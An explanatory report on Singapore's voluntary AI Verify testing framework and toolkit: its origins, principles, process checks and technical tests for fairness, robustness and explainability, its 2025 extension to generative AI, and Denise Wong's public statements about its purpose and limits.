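# Denise Wong and Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework and Toolkit

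## What is AI Verify, and how did Denise Wong come to speak for it?

AI Verify is a voluntary testing framework with a software toolkit for running the tests. Companies use it to check their own artificial intelligence (AI) systems against widely shared ethics principles such as fairness, transparency and human oversight. Two Singapore government bodies developed it, launched it in May 2022, and in June 2023 released its code for anyone to use. Denise Wong took over the AI governance portfolio at one of the two bodies in mid-2023 and has since been one of the main officials explaining AI Verify to the public.

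That body is the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency that both promotes and regulates Singapore's technology and media industries. Its partner, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), enforces the Personal Data Protection Act of 2012. The two agencies share senior staff, and Yeong Zee Kin and then Wong ran IMDA's data and AI group while also holding a top post at PDPC. This is how Wong, a data protection regulator, came to speak publicly for an AI testing tool.

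### The guidance that came first

Singapore began by advising companies rather than legislating. IMDA and PDPC published a discussion paper in June 2018 and developed it into the Model AI Governance Framework. The first edition came out in January 2019 and the second a year later. These dates come from MDDI's *Background on Singapore’s AI Governance Work*, an annex to the launch announcement (MDDI is the later name of the ministry that oversees IMDA).

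The Model Framework starts from two principles: decisions that rely on AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI systems should put human well-being first. In *AI Verify*, written about a year after the launch, the think tank Future of Privacy Forum explained that the Model Framework turns these principles into recommended practices for companies in four areas: internal governance, the degree of human involvement in decisions, the management of data and models, and communication with the people affected. For instance, a company weighs the probability and severity of harm to decide how closely a person should supervise a system. The advice is for private companies that use AI, while government agencies follow their own internal rules.

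The second edition came with the Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations, a checklist for comparing a company's internal processes with the Model Framework. It also came with two volumes of examples from companies that had adopted the framework's measures.

A company that worked through the checklist could tell customers or a board that it followed the guidance, but it had no standard way to show them the evidence. The checklist also dealt more with the company's processes than with how a given model behaved. IMDA and PDPC gave this as the reason for building something new, arguing in the annex that with AI in wider use, companies needed to demonstrate responsible practice in an "objective and verifiable way". Under AI Verify, a company still tests itself, but it runs the same tests as other companies and gets a report it can give to someone else.

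The Future of Privacy Forum also sees a European influence. In February 2020 the European Commission published a white paper on regulating AI, and drafts of the EU's AI Act followed, which could apply to companies well outside Europe. Singapore is a small market, more likely to accept other countries' rules than to set them. It kept its own approach voluntary, but a test that companies could match to several countries' rules had obvious appeal. This is partly the forum's inference about what officials had in mind, but it is consistent with the annex. One of the three aims officials listed there was to help companies selling in several markets bridge different governance frameworks.

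PDPC's *Developing the MVP for AI Governance Testing Framework*, dated 14 July 2021, set out the design. Each ethics principle had a definition, a set of criteria, steps for testing each criterion, and a metric. The last element was to be a threshold, meaning an acceptable value for the metric. PDPC acknowledged that neither industry nor regulators had agreed on thresholds for most of these metrics, and promised to work on them in later versions.

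### Davos and the first ten companies

Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Communications and Information, announced AI Verify on 25 May 2022 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. The ministry published the official release, *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (Ministry of Communications and Information, 2022), a day later. In it the ministry called AI Verify a "minimum viable product", a software development term for a product with just enough features for early users to try it and give feedback.

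The toolkit had few features. According to the annex, it worked with common kinds of predictive AI, which sort cases into classes or estimate values, as a credit-scoring model does. It mostly needed data in tables, with limited support for images, and took models of up to about two gigabytes. It covered eight of the eleven principles that officials had identified in international guidelines. The ministry also attached two disclaimers that AI Verify has carried ever since: it sets no ethical standards, and a system tested with it may still be biased or unsafe.

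Ten companies, the ministry wrote, had "already tested and/or provided feedback":

- Amazon Web Services (AWS)
- DBS Bank
- Google
- Meta
- Microsoft
- Singapore Airlines
- NCS, an IT services firm in the Singtel group, jointly with Singapore's Land Transport Authority
- Standard Chartered Bank
- UCARE.AI
- X0PA.AI

The "and/or" matters because only some of the ten describe any testing in the statements IMDA collected as *Quotes from Industry and Partners*. NCS had run an early version of the software on a transport project in April 2022, and X0PA.AI, which sells hiring software, wrote of working on the toolkit with IMDA. DBS had helped to develop and test "some of their approaches over the years". AWS and Google wrote that they had contributed but didn't mention a test, while Meta and Microsoft offered praise without describing any use of the toolkit. It would be safer to call the ten a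 consultation group that included some testers. The list also varies slightly between sources. *AI Verify Testing Framework*, a later page from AI Verify Foundation, gives the Land Transport Authority its own entry and includes another company, Basis.AI.

### What the international pilot produced

A week after Davos, at a conference in Singapore, Teo invited companies from any country to join a pilot. They would get early access to the toolkit, run it on their own premises so that no data or models left the company, and use the resulting reports as they wished. In return, IMDA wanted feedback and, eventually, benchmarks. In *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the ATxAI Conference*, Teo (2022) hoped that with enough users, the participants could together work out "acceptable levels of attainment", the thresholds that PDPC had been unable to supply the year before.

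People outside the pilot could see little of the toolkit because only registered participants could get it. Sarah Cameron of the law firm Pinsent Masons said this in Out-Law News' *Singapore launches world’s first AI testing framework and toolkit*, and added that some early users had spoken well of the toolkit on a conference panel.

A year on, Teo reported that AI Verify had "attracted interest from over 50 companies", and IMDA named IBM, Dell, Hitachi and the bank UBS among them. Neither Teo nor IMDA said that all 50 had tested their systems or gave a number for completed tests, though later reports can easily misread the figure that way. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify users* page lists five companies as users of the original tool: Dell, IBM, Singapore Airlines, STRIDES Digital and X0PA.AI. Singapore Airlines and X0PA.AI had started before the pilot opened. There were probably more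 users, since Teo also mentioned a showcase that included UBS, and a company may have good reasons to keep its test results private. Still, five accounts are limited evidence, and the foundation that published them exists to promote the tool.

X0PA.AI had the easiest time using the toolkit. Its model, which predicts which applicants an employer will shortlist, was a type the toolkit could handle. In AI Verify Foundation's *Minimising Biases in Hiring*, the company reports spending about two weeks learning what inputs the software needed and what outputs it produced. It then built a data pipeline to repeat the bias checks at any time, and used the fairness metrics to decide which features to train the model on.

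Singapore Airlines had more trouble. It chose to test Joey, a chatbot that answers staff questions about human resources by finding and ranking relevant documents, but the toolkit did not support Joey's language model. The airline instead used the written framework and process checks, which examine documents and other evidence that a company followed a given practice. Even that took a substantial amount of time, according to AI Verify Foundation's *From beta testing to success*. Afterwards, the airline built tests of the relevant principles into several stages of AI development and improved its model card (a short document describing a model) with a visual aid showing how explainable the model was. The airline, one of the best-known early users, therefore seems to have benefited mostly from the framework and process checks, and little from the software.

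IBM piloted AI Verify on credit risk. Its main suggestion, in AI Verify Foundation's *IBM’s Journey Towards Responsible AI Adoption with AI Verify*, was that IMDA should seek international help with the tests for robustness, explainability and fairness, the only principles for which the toolkit has technical tests. STRIDES Digital, an arm of the Singapore transport operator SMRT, tried the tool on a model that predicts how busy electric vehicle charging points will be. AI Verify Foundation dates that trial to June 2023, the same month the code became public.

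The effect of the feedback is harder to establish. The tool grew during the pilot year. By June 2023 it could handle most image datasets as well as tables, and its process checks covered all eleven principles, up from eight in the first version. IMDA did not link either change to a particular company's comments. However, IBM's request for outside help closely matches the reason IMDA gave for its next step.

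### Open source and a foundation to look after it

On 7 June 2023 Teo announced that Singapore would make AI Verify open source and set up the AI Verify Foundation to look after it. The code is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify the software, including in commercial products. Bird & Bird, a law firm, pointed out that companies could therefore build AI Verify into their own systems, and that testing and advisory firms could include it in the services they sell. Outside developers could also add new tests as plugins. The change removed one obstacle to wide adoption, since the Future of Privacy Forum had argued shortly before that the tool would need to be available to companies at little or no cost.

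IMDA said its reason was that the science of testing AI was young and no single agency could develop it. The AI Verify Foundation says, "We cannot develop AI testing alone". In *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo*, Teo (2023) expected that involving developers and researchers would produce "new and better testing tools".

IMDA also had a more pressing reason to want help. ChatGPT had appeared since the Davos launch, and Teo joked that a year earlier people might have taken the name for a dating app. Public attention had moved to generative AI, which produces text or images, but AI Verify could test only older kinds of AI. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) states this limit plainly and still labels the toolkit a minimum viable product. When IMDA released the tool in June 2023, it hoped that the open-source community would help extend it to generative AI.

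The foundation is a not-for-profit subsidiary of IMDA. It started with seven premier members, who set its strategy and decide what AI Verify should do next: IMDA itself, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce, and Aicadium, an AI company owned by Singapore's state investor, Temasek. Dozens of general members also joined. IMDA described the foundation as a neutral platform. It seems neutral among rival companies, but less so between the companies and the public, because several of the firms steering the tool also sell the kinds of system it is meant to test.

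According to the same announcement, reproduced in Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation*, Singapore did not then intend to pass a general law on AI. IMDA argued that testing tools and standards had to be ready before regulation could work, and presented its own work as preparation for that.

### Where Wong comes in

Wong did not create AI Verify. Yeong Zee Kin was responsible for it during its development and launch, as both IMDA's assistant chief executive for data innovation and protection and deputy commissioner of PDPC. A biography from the Singapore Academy of Law (2025) credits Yeong with leading the work on the Model AI Governance Framework too. Yeong and two IMDA colleagues explained the pilot to the 2023 Davos audience in *How Singapore is developing trustworthy AI* (Yeong, Lee and Tan), and Yeong was still speaking as deputy commissioner that April.

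Before joining IMDA, Wong was a law clerk and assistant registrar at Singapore's Supreme Court and then a state counsel in the Attorney-General's Chambers. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *Ms. Denise Wong*, she joined IMDA on 1 September 2021, seven weeks after PDPC had published its plan for the testing framework, but in a different part of the agency. There she led the team that took amendments on social media harms through Parliament, set up the office that regulates social media platforms, and oversaw work against online misinformation and telephone scams. This was her field when Teo spoke at Davos.

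Wong became deputy commissioner of PDPC on 1 July 2023, a little over three weeks after AI Verify went open source, and also took over Yeong's post at IMDA. She became commissioner on 1 April 2026. PDPC's *Ms Denise Wong Appointed as Commissioner of Singapore’s Personal Data Protection Commission* (2026) credits her with work on a data protection trustmark and on schemes for trying out privacy technologies, but does not list AI Verify among her achievements. It confirms that she keeps the IMDA post, in which she oversees Singapore's data and AI governance policies.

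As commissioner, she makes enforcement decisions under the Personal Data Protection Act, and companies must comply with them. She speaks about AI Verify in her IMDA role, where she can recommend the tool and help shape it, but companies don't have to use it. The framework's largest revision so far, which extended it to generative AI in May 2025, came while she held the IMDA post.

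## How does AI Verify test an AI system?

AI Verify has two parts. The testing framework is a document that lists what a company should check under each ethics principle and what counts as evidence. The toolkit is software that runs technical tests on a model, records the company's answers to the checklist and combines both in a report.

Companies run the toolkit on their own computers and do not need special hardware. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 quick start guide* specifies a Linux machine with more than four processor cores and more than 16 gigabytes of memory.

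### The principles

PDPC's 2021 design paper listed twelve principles. Officials later merged two of them, repeatability (the owner can get the same result again) and reproducibility (an independent party can get the same result), which left eleven. The 2022 version covered eight of these, according to *Singapore’s A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website. The definitions below condense the current text, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI*.

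| Principle | Short definition | In the 2022 version? | How companies check predictive AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People affected by the system get suitable information about its use and limits | Yes | Process checks |
| Explainability | People can see which factors led to a decision | Yes | Process checks and technical test |
| Repeatability / reproducibility | The system gives consistent results, and an independent party can reproduce them | Yes | Process checks |
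| Safety | The system does not harm people, and the company works to reduce the risks | Yes | Process checks |
| Security | The company protects the system and its data from unauthorised access, changes or disruption | No | Process checks |
| Robustness | The system keeps working despite attacks or unexpected input | Yes | Process checks and technical test |
| Fairness | The system does not discriminate unintentionally and inappropriately | Yes | Process checks and technical test |
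| Data governance | The company manages the quality, origin and lawful use of its data | No | Process checks |
| Accountability | Named people and structures answer for the system | Yes | Process checks |
| Human agency and oversight | People can step in and override the system | Yes | Process checks |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | The system benefits people and the planet | No | Process checks |

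Yeong and colleagues explained that security and data governance were left out at first because well-developed ways of testing them already existed internationally. They gave no reason for leaving out inclusive growth, which is probably the hardest of the eleven to turn into a check. The data governance checks, added later, still rely on existing schemes. For example, a company can cite Singapore's Data Protection Trustmark as evidence of good practice.

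For predictive AI, AI Verify assesses eight of its eleven principles only through process checks. This is partly unavoidable, since software can't find out who is accountable for a model by running the model. Most of an AI Verify report is therefore based on the company's documents and its own account of them.

### From a principle to a line in the report

Explainability is a good example of the process because it has just one check of each kind. The details come from AI Verify Foundation's *Summary Report* (2023), a 71-page sample for a fictional ABC Company, whose model predicts whether a loan applicant will default.

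The desired outcome in the process check is that the company prefers models that can explain their decisions or that people can interpret without extra tools. As part of the process for reaching that outcome, a company that chooses a less explainable model should record its reasons, the risks and the trade-offs in an internal document, which serves as evidence for the check.

The company then answers "Yes", "No" or "Not Applicable" and can add an explanation. "Yes" means the company has followed the practice and has documents to prove it. ABC Company answered "No" and gave no reason. The sample report therefore lists the outcome as not fully implemented, warns that the company may be unable to tell stakeholders how the model reaches its recommendations, and advises it to document its choice.

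ABC Company's model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and is one of the easiest models to interpret. The warning still appears because the company answered "No", and for this check the toolkit uses only the company's answer, whether "Yes" or "No", without examining the model. Each checklist entry in the sample shows the company's answer and explanation but not the underlying document, so an outside reader would have to ask for it.

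The technical test for explainability does use the model. It calculates how much each input contributed to the predictions, and the report shows the result as a bar chart with standard advice on sharing it.

The sample's summary page shows that 32 of the 85 process checks were marked "Yes", 29 "No" and 24 "Not Applicable". There is no overall score or pass mark. The page also lists all three technical tests as "successfully run", which means only that the software finished them. A hurried reader could mistake this for three passes, but the model did badly in one of the tests.

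### What the technical tests measure

The toolkit uses black-box testing, which means it feeds data into a model and analyzes the outputs without inspecting the model's inner workings. The company supplies the model, a test dataset and, for robustness and fairness tests, the correct answers.

The toolkit handles models that sort cases into two or more classes and regression models, which estimate a number. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Standalone model vs Model pipeline*, a company can give it access in three ways:

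- **A model file** built with scikit-learn, XGBoost, LightGBM, TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch (common machine learning libraries), for data in tables.
- **A pipeline**, meaning the model together with the code that prepares its data, built with scikit-learn, Keras or PyTorch. This is the only route for images.
- **A connection to a running model**, built with any software, for data in tables.

Most of the tests come from outside IMDA. Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog, lists the open-source packages in the 2023 toolkit, which include fairness software from IBM and Microsoft, robustness software from IBM and explainability software from Salesforce. Outside specialists can check the results more easily because they can study the same methods elsewhere.

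**Explainability.** The main method is SHAP, which estimates how much each of the model's inputs, such as income or age, contributes to a prediction. It is based on Shapley values, a way of dividing a payout among players who earned it together, with the inputs as the players and the prediction as the payout. SHAP estimates how much the prediction changes when an input is added to the others, averaged over the different orders in which the inputs could be added. The toolkit then ranks the inputs by the average size of their contributions across all predictions.

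In the sample report's chart, the loan amount ranks first of eight inputs, followed by income, age, gender and race. A real bank would want to know that its model relied on gender and race, and the fairness test might not reveal this because it compares results, not inputs. But the chart shows only the size of each contribution, not whether a higher income raises or lowers the predicted risk.

The AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* describes two other methods that can show this. A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction as one input changes and the others keep the values found in the data. Accumulated local effects adds up the changes in the prediction over many small steps in one input. It is usually more reliable when inputs are related, as age and income often are.

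The **robustness** test compares a model's accuracy on the original data with its accuracy on altered data. For images, the toolkit applies distortions such as blur. For tables, it uses a method called Boundary Attack, which adds enough noise to a case that the model gets it wrong, then removes as much noise as it can while the model stays wrong.

The accuracy of ABC Company's model fell from 50% to 26%, and according to the report, the model may not be robust. Much of the fall is due to the altered data. One applicant in the sample is 86 years old, with gender coded as 1 and race as 2. After the attack, the applicant is 0 years old, with a gender code of about 233,601 and a race code of about 37,768. No bank would receive such an application, so the result is little evidence of how the model would handle ordinary errors. AI Verify Foundation cautions that the method was designed for images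 and is "not well-tested" on tables. The image test seems more useful because real cameras do take blurred pictures.

**Fairness.** For models that sort cases into classes, this test compares how often the model is right or wrong for different groups, such as men and women. The framework lists ten possible measures for these models. It lists two more for regression models, which compare the size of the errors between groups. Toolkit 2.0 also includes tests from Veritas, a project led by Singapore's central bank, which show how much less accurate a fairer result would be.

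### A loan example

In a hypothetical example, a bank tests a loan model on 200 creditworthy applicants from group A and 200 from group B. The model approves 180 from group A (90%) and 150 from group B (75%), a gap of 15 percentage points. Approving a creditworthy applicant counts as a true positive, and the toolkit calls this measure true positive rate parity.

Before the toolkit can produce this figure, the bank has to choose the sensitive attribute that defines the groups. The framework's examples include gender, race, religion and nationality, and it refers companies to local rules on discrimination. If the bank tests only for gender, the test will not show a gap between races.

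The bank also has to choose a fairness measure, and the toolkit provides a decision tree to help. In AI Verify Foundation's *9 select fairness metrics using fainess tree*, the user names the benefit at stake, such as a loan, and the groups that should and should not receive it. The user then selects one to three outcomes that would count as fair, records the reasons and answers further questions, and the tree leads to a measure.

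This choice can change the result completely. Suppose the model also approves some applicants who are not creditworthy, 36 in group A and 30 in group B:

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of creditworthy applicants approved | 180 of 200 (90%) | 150 of 200 (75%) | 15 points |
| Share of approved applicants who are not creditworthy | 36 of 216 (16.7%) | 30 of 180 (16.7%) | None |

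The same model shows no gap on the second measure, false discovery rate parity. This measure suits a bank worried about bad loans, while the first suits an applicant who fears an unfair refusal. The sample report puts the chosen measures in its main pages and the others in an annex, so a careful reader could still find the 15-point gap.

Finally, the bank has to decide how large a gap it will accept. According to the toolkit, the gap should ideally be close to zero. The toolkit suggests remedies if the company finds the gap unacceptable, such as looking for bias in the data, but sets no limit. PDPC had hoped in 2021 to add thresholds in later versions, but the current text still leaves this decision to the company. Under the framework, the company should document how it chose its measures and, where feasible, consult the affected communities about what fairness means.

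The bank's report would show that the model turns away creditworthy people in group B more often, but not why, whether the gap is lawful, or whether the test data resemble the bank's real customers. The label "creditworthy" may itself be unreliable, because a bank rarely finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. With 200 people in each group, the true gap could be anywhere from about 8 to 22 points at a standard 95% margin of error, but the sample report gives single figures with no margin.

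The sample also contains mistakes. Its annex swaps the definitions of the false negative and false positive rates, so a reader could confuse refusing good applicants with approving bad ones. Some of its figures also conflict. By the annex's own definitions, the false discovery rate and the positive predictive value always add up to 100%, so the gap between two groups must be the same size on both measures, but the sample shows gaps of 0.04 and 0.026. The sample uses mock data, and these faults may be limited to it, but a company should check such figures before giving its own report to a customer.

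### The 2025 revision for generative AI

On 29 May 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation released a revised framework that covers generative AI as well as predictive AI, which they call "traditional AI". The eleven principles stayed the same. Each item now lists an outcome, a process and the required evidence, and the company still answers "Yes", "No" or "Not Applicable".

The checklist now has 107 process checks and five technical tests, up from 85 and three in the 2023 sample. Ten of these 112 items apply only to generative AI, eight only to predictive AI, and the other 94 to both. The accountability checks increased from eight to 16, and the new ones include checks on choosing suppliers, shutting systems down safely and keeping an inventory of AI systems.

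The items that apply only to generative AI address problems that a credit-scoring model doesn't have. For instance, companies should label AI-generated content, record where content came from, prevent illegal output, check the model's answers for personal data and reassess the risks after training the model further.

The technical tests for generative AI also differ, covering safety, robustness and fairness but not explainability. AI Verify Foundation acknowledges that it may be impossible to explain how some models produced a given output, and recommends clear communication and accountability in such cases. To test safety and fairness, the company runs sets of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers and has people try to make the system misbehave (red-teaming). To test robustness, it adds typos or swaps in synonyms and checks whether the system's scores fall. The company runs these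 tests with Project Moonshot, a separate tool, and again decides which scores are acceptable.

One of the smaller edits removed a rare numerical limit. In the 2023 sample, a company checked whether a model gave the same output for the same input, and a statistical formula set how much variation to accept for normally distributed data. The new version requires only "consistent" output within limits that the system's owner sets. The old rule would have been hard to apply to a chatbot, which may word the same answer differently each time. But the looser rule also covers predictive models, for which the stricter one could have stayed in place.

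The fairness checks for generative AI are also less extensive. Those on choosing a fairness measure, naming sensitive attributes and consulting affected communities apply only to predictive AI. A company testing a recruitment chatbot would still look for output that harms particular groups, but these checks would not require it to name the groups in advance.

The framework is available as a PDF and a spreadsheet. AI Verify Foundation also offers software that records the process checks and produces a summary report, but only for generative AI. For predictive AI, the documentation for toolkit 2.0 still refers to the older set of 85 checks. A bank that wants to test a credit model against the current framework may therefore have to run the toolkit's technical tests and complete the new checklist separately.

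## What does Wong say AI Verify is for, and where does she say it falls short?

Wong argues AI Verify saves companies money. They get a free set of tests instead of building their own, and they can reuse some of the work abroad because IMDA has matched the framework to guidance from other countries. She also thinks testing real systems helps governments and companies agree on good practice. She has acknowledged some limits, but the most important disclaimers come from IMDA's documents.

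### Her case for a shared toolkit

In October 2023, three months after taking over the AI governance portfolio, Wong spoke in Kyoto at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual United Nations meeting. She described AI Verify as a toolkit that companies can adapt for their own use, "so it lowers the cost of compliance for companies". Her remarks are taken from IGF's transcript, *Open Forum #131 AI is here. Are countries ready, or not?* (2023), which consists of raw captions that may contain errors.

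AI Verify is voluntary, so "compliance" probably means the rules and demands that companies face elsewhere. Later in the session, an audience member asked what kept the speakers awake at night. Wong first named fragmentation, saying that laws that differ between countries raise costs for everyone. She also worried that technology would leave vulnerable groups behind and that opaque AI systems might divide ethnic and cultural groups.

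Wong did not estimate the saving. Some saving is plausible, since a company that uses AI Verify does not have to write its own tests or checklist. But its staff still have to gather the evidence, and Singapore Airlines spent substantial time on the process checks alone. The tool saves money abroad only if customers and regulators there accept the results.

At another Kyoto session, on the G7 countries' guidance for developers of advanced AI, Wong urged governments and companies to work together on concrete projects, "getting your hands dirty on what responsible AI really means". The IGF captions of that session don't contain the name AI Verify, but they do contain a reference to a platform for discussion that Singapore "launched" in June 2023, probably the AI Verify Foundation.

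Wong returned to both arguments in later years. In a speech to the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) in Singapore on 17 July 2024, *Keynote Address by Deputy Commissioner, Denise Wong*, Wong (2024) argued that tools and frameworks based on common principles help to build trust, but she did not mention AI Verify. In *Balancing Act*, an interview first published on 26 July, Wong (2024) recommended the AI Verify toolkit and Project Moonshot, a newer tool for generative AI, as free, open-source ways for companies to test their own systems. Roy Choudhury's profile from the same year, *Denise Wong, Assistant Chief Executive and Deputy Commissioner of PDPC*, quotes her on working with industry through the foundation to create guidance that is "both practical and implementable".

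At the IAPP's next Singapore conference, on 9 July 2025, Wong said regulators could help companies by "setting clear expectations of what 'good' looks like" (*Keynote Address by Deputy Commissioner, Denise Wong, at IAPP Asia 2025*, Wong, 2025). AI Verify sets such expectations for governance practices by naming each one in its checklist, but it does much less for test results because it sets no thresholds for them.

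In these speeches and interviews, Wong doesn't discuss the Davos launch, the first ten companies or the international pilot, all of which came before she took the post. She also doesn't discuss the missing thresholds, or how far an outsider can trust a company's own answers to the checklist. Those two subjects matter more because they affect every AI Verify report companies produce today.

### Does using AI Verify mean meeting other frameworks?

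Wong made her boldest claim for AI Verify in July 2025, in an interview with Clarice Foo of the data protection company Straits Interactive. Foo (2025), in *PDPC’s Denise Wong on Building Trust in Singapore’s Data and AI Future*, quotes her as saying that Singapore tries to map each of its frameworks to others. She gave three examples for AI Verify:

- the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)
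- ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI
- the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire for organisations that work with advanced AI

Wong concluded that a company using AI Verify "would most likely be aligned with these other frameworks too", which would lower its costs.

A mapping, or crosswalk, is a table that puts items from one framework next to related items from another. In the first crosswalk, NIST (2023) and IMDA matched AI Verify to the AI Risk Management Framework. For example, they matched NIST's first outcome, that an organisation has effective policies for managing AI risks, to checks from eight of AI Verify's eleven principles, including transparency, safety and fairness.

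According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework*, the items in this table do not match one to one, and the table leaves out AI Verify's technical tests because NIST has no testing software to match them to. The tests can still supply useful evidence. For instance, NIST suggests comparing how a system performs for different groups, and AI Verify's fairness test does that.

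The mapping can save a company time by showing which documents it can reuse, but it cannot prove that the company meets NIST's framework.

A company can use AI Verify and still do badly. The fictional ABC Company in the sample report answered "No" to about a third of the process checks, so it could not cite those practices as evidence for any other framework.

In May 2025, NIST and IMDA mapped the revised AI Verify framework to NIST's Generative AI Profile, a long list of suggested actions (NIST, 2025). Nineteen of those actions appear next to the same AI Verify check, Accountability 9.10.1, so a "Yes" to that check is weak evidence that a company has taken all nineteen. NIST warns in *Crosswalk Documents* that listing a mapping does not imply endorsement or mean that either framework fully covers the other.

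The gap is wider for ISO/IEC 42001. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) covers only the controls in the standard's Annex A. It leaves out the standard's numbered clauses on matters such as assessing and treating AI risks. A separate mapping, which Microsoft provided and NIST hosts on its website, includes them. A company that wants an ISO certificate has to satisfy those clauses and convince an outside auditor. The foundation's mapping is also older than the 2025 revision of AI Verify. It cites a group of "organisational considerations" that is no longer separate in the current checklist, so a company would have to work out where those checks went.

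Under the G7 framework, a company has to submit its own report. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes structured questions about the 11 actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The OECD estimates that answering them takes three to four hours. AI Verify records could make that quicker, but the G7 wrote the code for developers of the most advanced systems, so a bank with a credit-scoring model is not its main audience.

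Other officials have made similar or stronger claims. MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* treats the 2023 mapping as having achieved "interoperability" between the two countries' frameworks. According to the AI Verify Foundation, Teo announced in 2025 that the newer mapping would make it easier for businesses to meet AI safety obligations in both countries. "Easier" is reasonable, because a company that can honestly answer "Yes" to the mapped checks has probably done much of the work for NIST's voluntary framework and part of the work for the ISO standard. Wong's "most likely" is fair for such a company, at least for NIST's framework, but not for everyone who uses AI Verify.

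### The limits Wong has stated, and the official disclaimers

Wong acknowledged in Kyoto that the toolkit covered what she called "discriminative AI", meaning predictive AI, and not generative AI. She also said of the foundation, then four months old, that "we are learning how to do open source foundations as we go along". It had just over 80 member companies at the time, and by July 2025 she put the number at more than 200. Membership is a poor measure of whether Singapore has learned to run an open-source project, though, since a company can join without contributing code.

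In the July 2025 interview, Wong said, "It's not perfect, but it's a reference for developers", but she did not say what was imperfect. By "it" she may have meant Project Moonshot, which she had just named as an example of the foundation's open-source tools, or all of those tools. She listed explainability among the things developers could assess, which is a test in the original toolkit but not one of the framework's tests for generative AI.

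IMDA had been more precise in 2022, when it stated that AI Verify neither sets ethical standards nor guarantees safety. In *Singapore’s A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, officials added that businesses choose their own benchmarks. An IMDA colleague of Wong's wrote in slides published by JTC 1 (2023), a joint committee of two international standards bodies, that AI Verify does not define "pass/fail" or certify that a system has met any standard, and that its purpose is to let organisations demonstrate their own claims.

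These disclaimers are more important than the limits Wong named. Those limits can ease as developers extend the toolkit to new kinds of AI and the foundation gains experience. But even with better software, a customer can't treat a company's AI Verify report as a certificate as long as the company sets its own benchmarks and runs its own tests. Wong doesn't repeat the disclaimers in the speeches and interviews described here, so a listener who knew AI Verify only from her July 2025 remark about other frameworks could easily overestimate what a report proves.

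### How Singapore extended testing to generative AI

IMDA was already working on generative AI when Wong spoke in Kyoto. It had published a discussion paper in June 2023, a format she said it chose because nobody yet knew all the answers. In May 2024 IMDA and the foundation completed a Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, which sets out nine areas for companies and governments to consider. Wong told Foo that the framework identified the main issues but raised another question: "what does that mean in terms of actually testing AI systems?"

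Project Moonshot was the first practical answer. IMDA's *From labs to policy* (2025) traces it to questions from Google and other technology companies about how to choose a large language model and make sure an application was safe. A small IMDA team, helped by an intern, built the first prototype within weeks. IBM, DataRobot and Temasek later supported the project.

Moonshot combines benchmarking, which scores a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, with red-teaming. Benchmarking makes it easier to compare models or versions, while red-teaming can find problems that nobody thought to cover in the fixed prompts.

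Moonshot did not solve the problem of what to test. A hospital that uses a language model to summarise patient records might worry most about an invented drug allergy in a summary, while a shop that uses one to answer customers might worry more about people tricking its chatbot into promising a refund. Both could run the same general benchmark and learn little about the failure they fear most.

IMDA and the foundation studied this problem in the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which they launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. IMDA's *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications* (2025) reports that the organisers paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations using generative AI applications, in ten industries including finance and healthcare. The testing ran from March to May 2025. Outside specialists took part, unlike in AI Verify's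 self-testing, but the organisations running the applications had still volunteered.

The main finding was that the risks of generative AI often depend on the industry, use, language and culture. Participants found it hard to narrow a long list of possible risks to the tests that mattered for one application. IMDA therefore recommended involving subject experts, such as doctors for a medical tool, throughout the life of an application. *The Straits Times' Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reported a related conclusion, that human experts were essential at every stage from designing the tests to interpreting the results.

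This finding weakens Wong's argument about cost. Although the software is free, companies still have to pay for a doctor's or lawyer's time, and a small company may employ neither. The evidence is also limited. Testers can learn a good deal about method from seventeen volunteers over about three months, but not how safe generative AI applications are in general.

IMDA turned the lessons into a draft Starter Kit for Safety Testing of LLM-Based Applications (LLM stands for large language model). It is a set of voluntary guidelines that takes a company step by step through choosing the relevant risks and then testing for them. The draft recommends tests for four common risks:

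- The application makes false statements (hallucination).
- It produces undesirable content.
- It discloses data that it should keep private.
- It gives in to prompts that someone has written to defeat its safeguards.

Companies can run tests with Project Moonshot. A public consultation on the draft kit ended on 25 June 2025. Two weeks later, in her IAPP speech, Wong told companies and regulators that the kit was "free for all" and asked for more feedback. She also announced that the pilot had become a lasting programme, the AI Assurance Sandbox, in which companies and testers keep working together under guidance from regulators.

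By mid-2025, Singapore had largely dealt with the gap Wong described in Kyoto with new tools, and it left the original toolkit to predictive AI.

### Voluntary practice and targeted laws

Foo asked Wong in July 2025 whether Singapore might adopt more prescriptive rules for high-risk uses of AI, as the EU has done. Wong said frameworks and testing should come first, so that people could agree on what good practice is, but she neither promised such rules nor ruled them out. She saw a narrower role for laws, which she described as "proportionate and targeted legislation to deal with the worst of harms". Her example was a temporary measure from 2024 against deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) during general elections. For most other uses of AI, she preferred codes of practice and practical steps that companies can take to make their applications safer.

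She had taken a similar position a year earlier at a panel in Singapore, which DPEX Network's *PDP Week 2024* (2024) covered. She said the government's approach was to use existing regulations and add guidelines that apply across industries, and that regulators needed to understand the "broader architecture" before writing detailed obligations.

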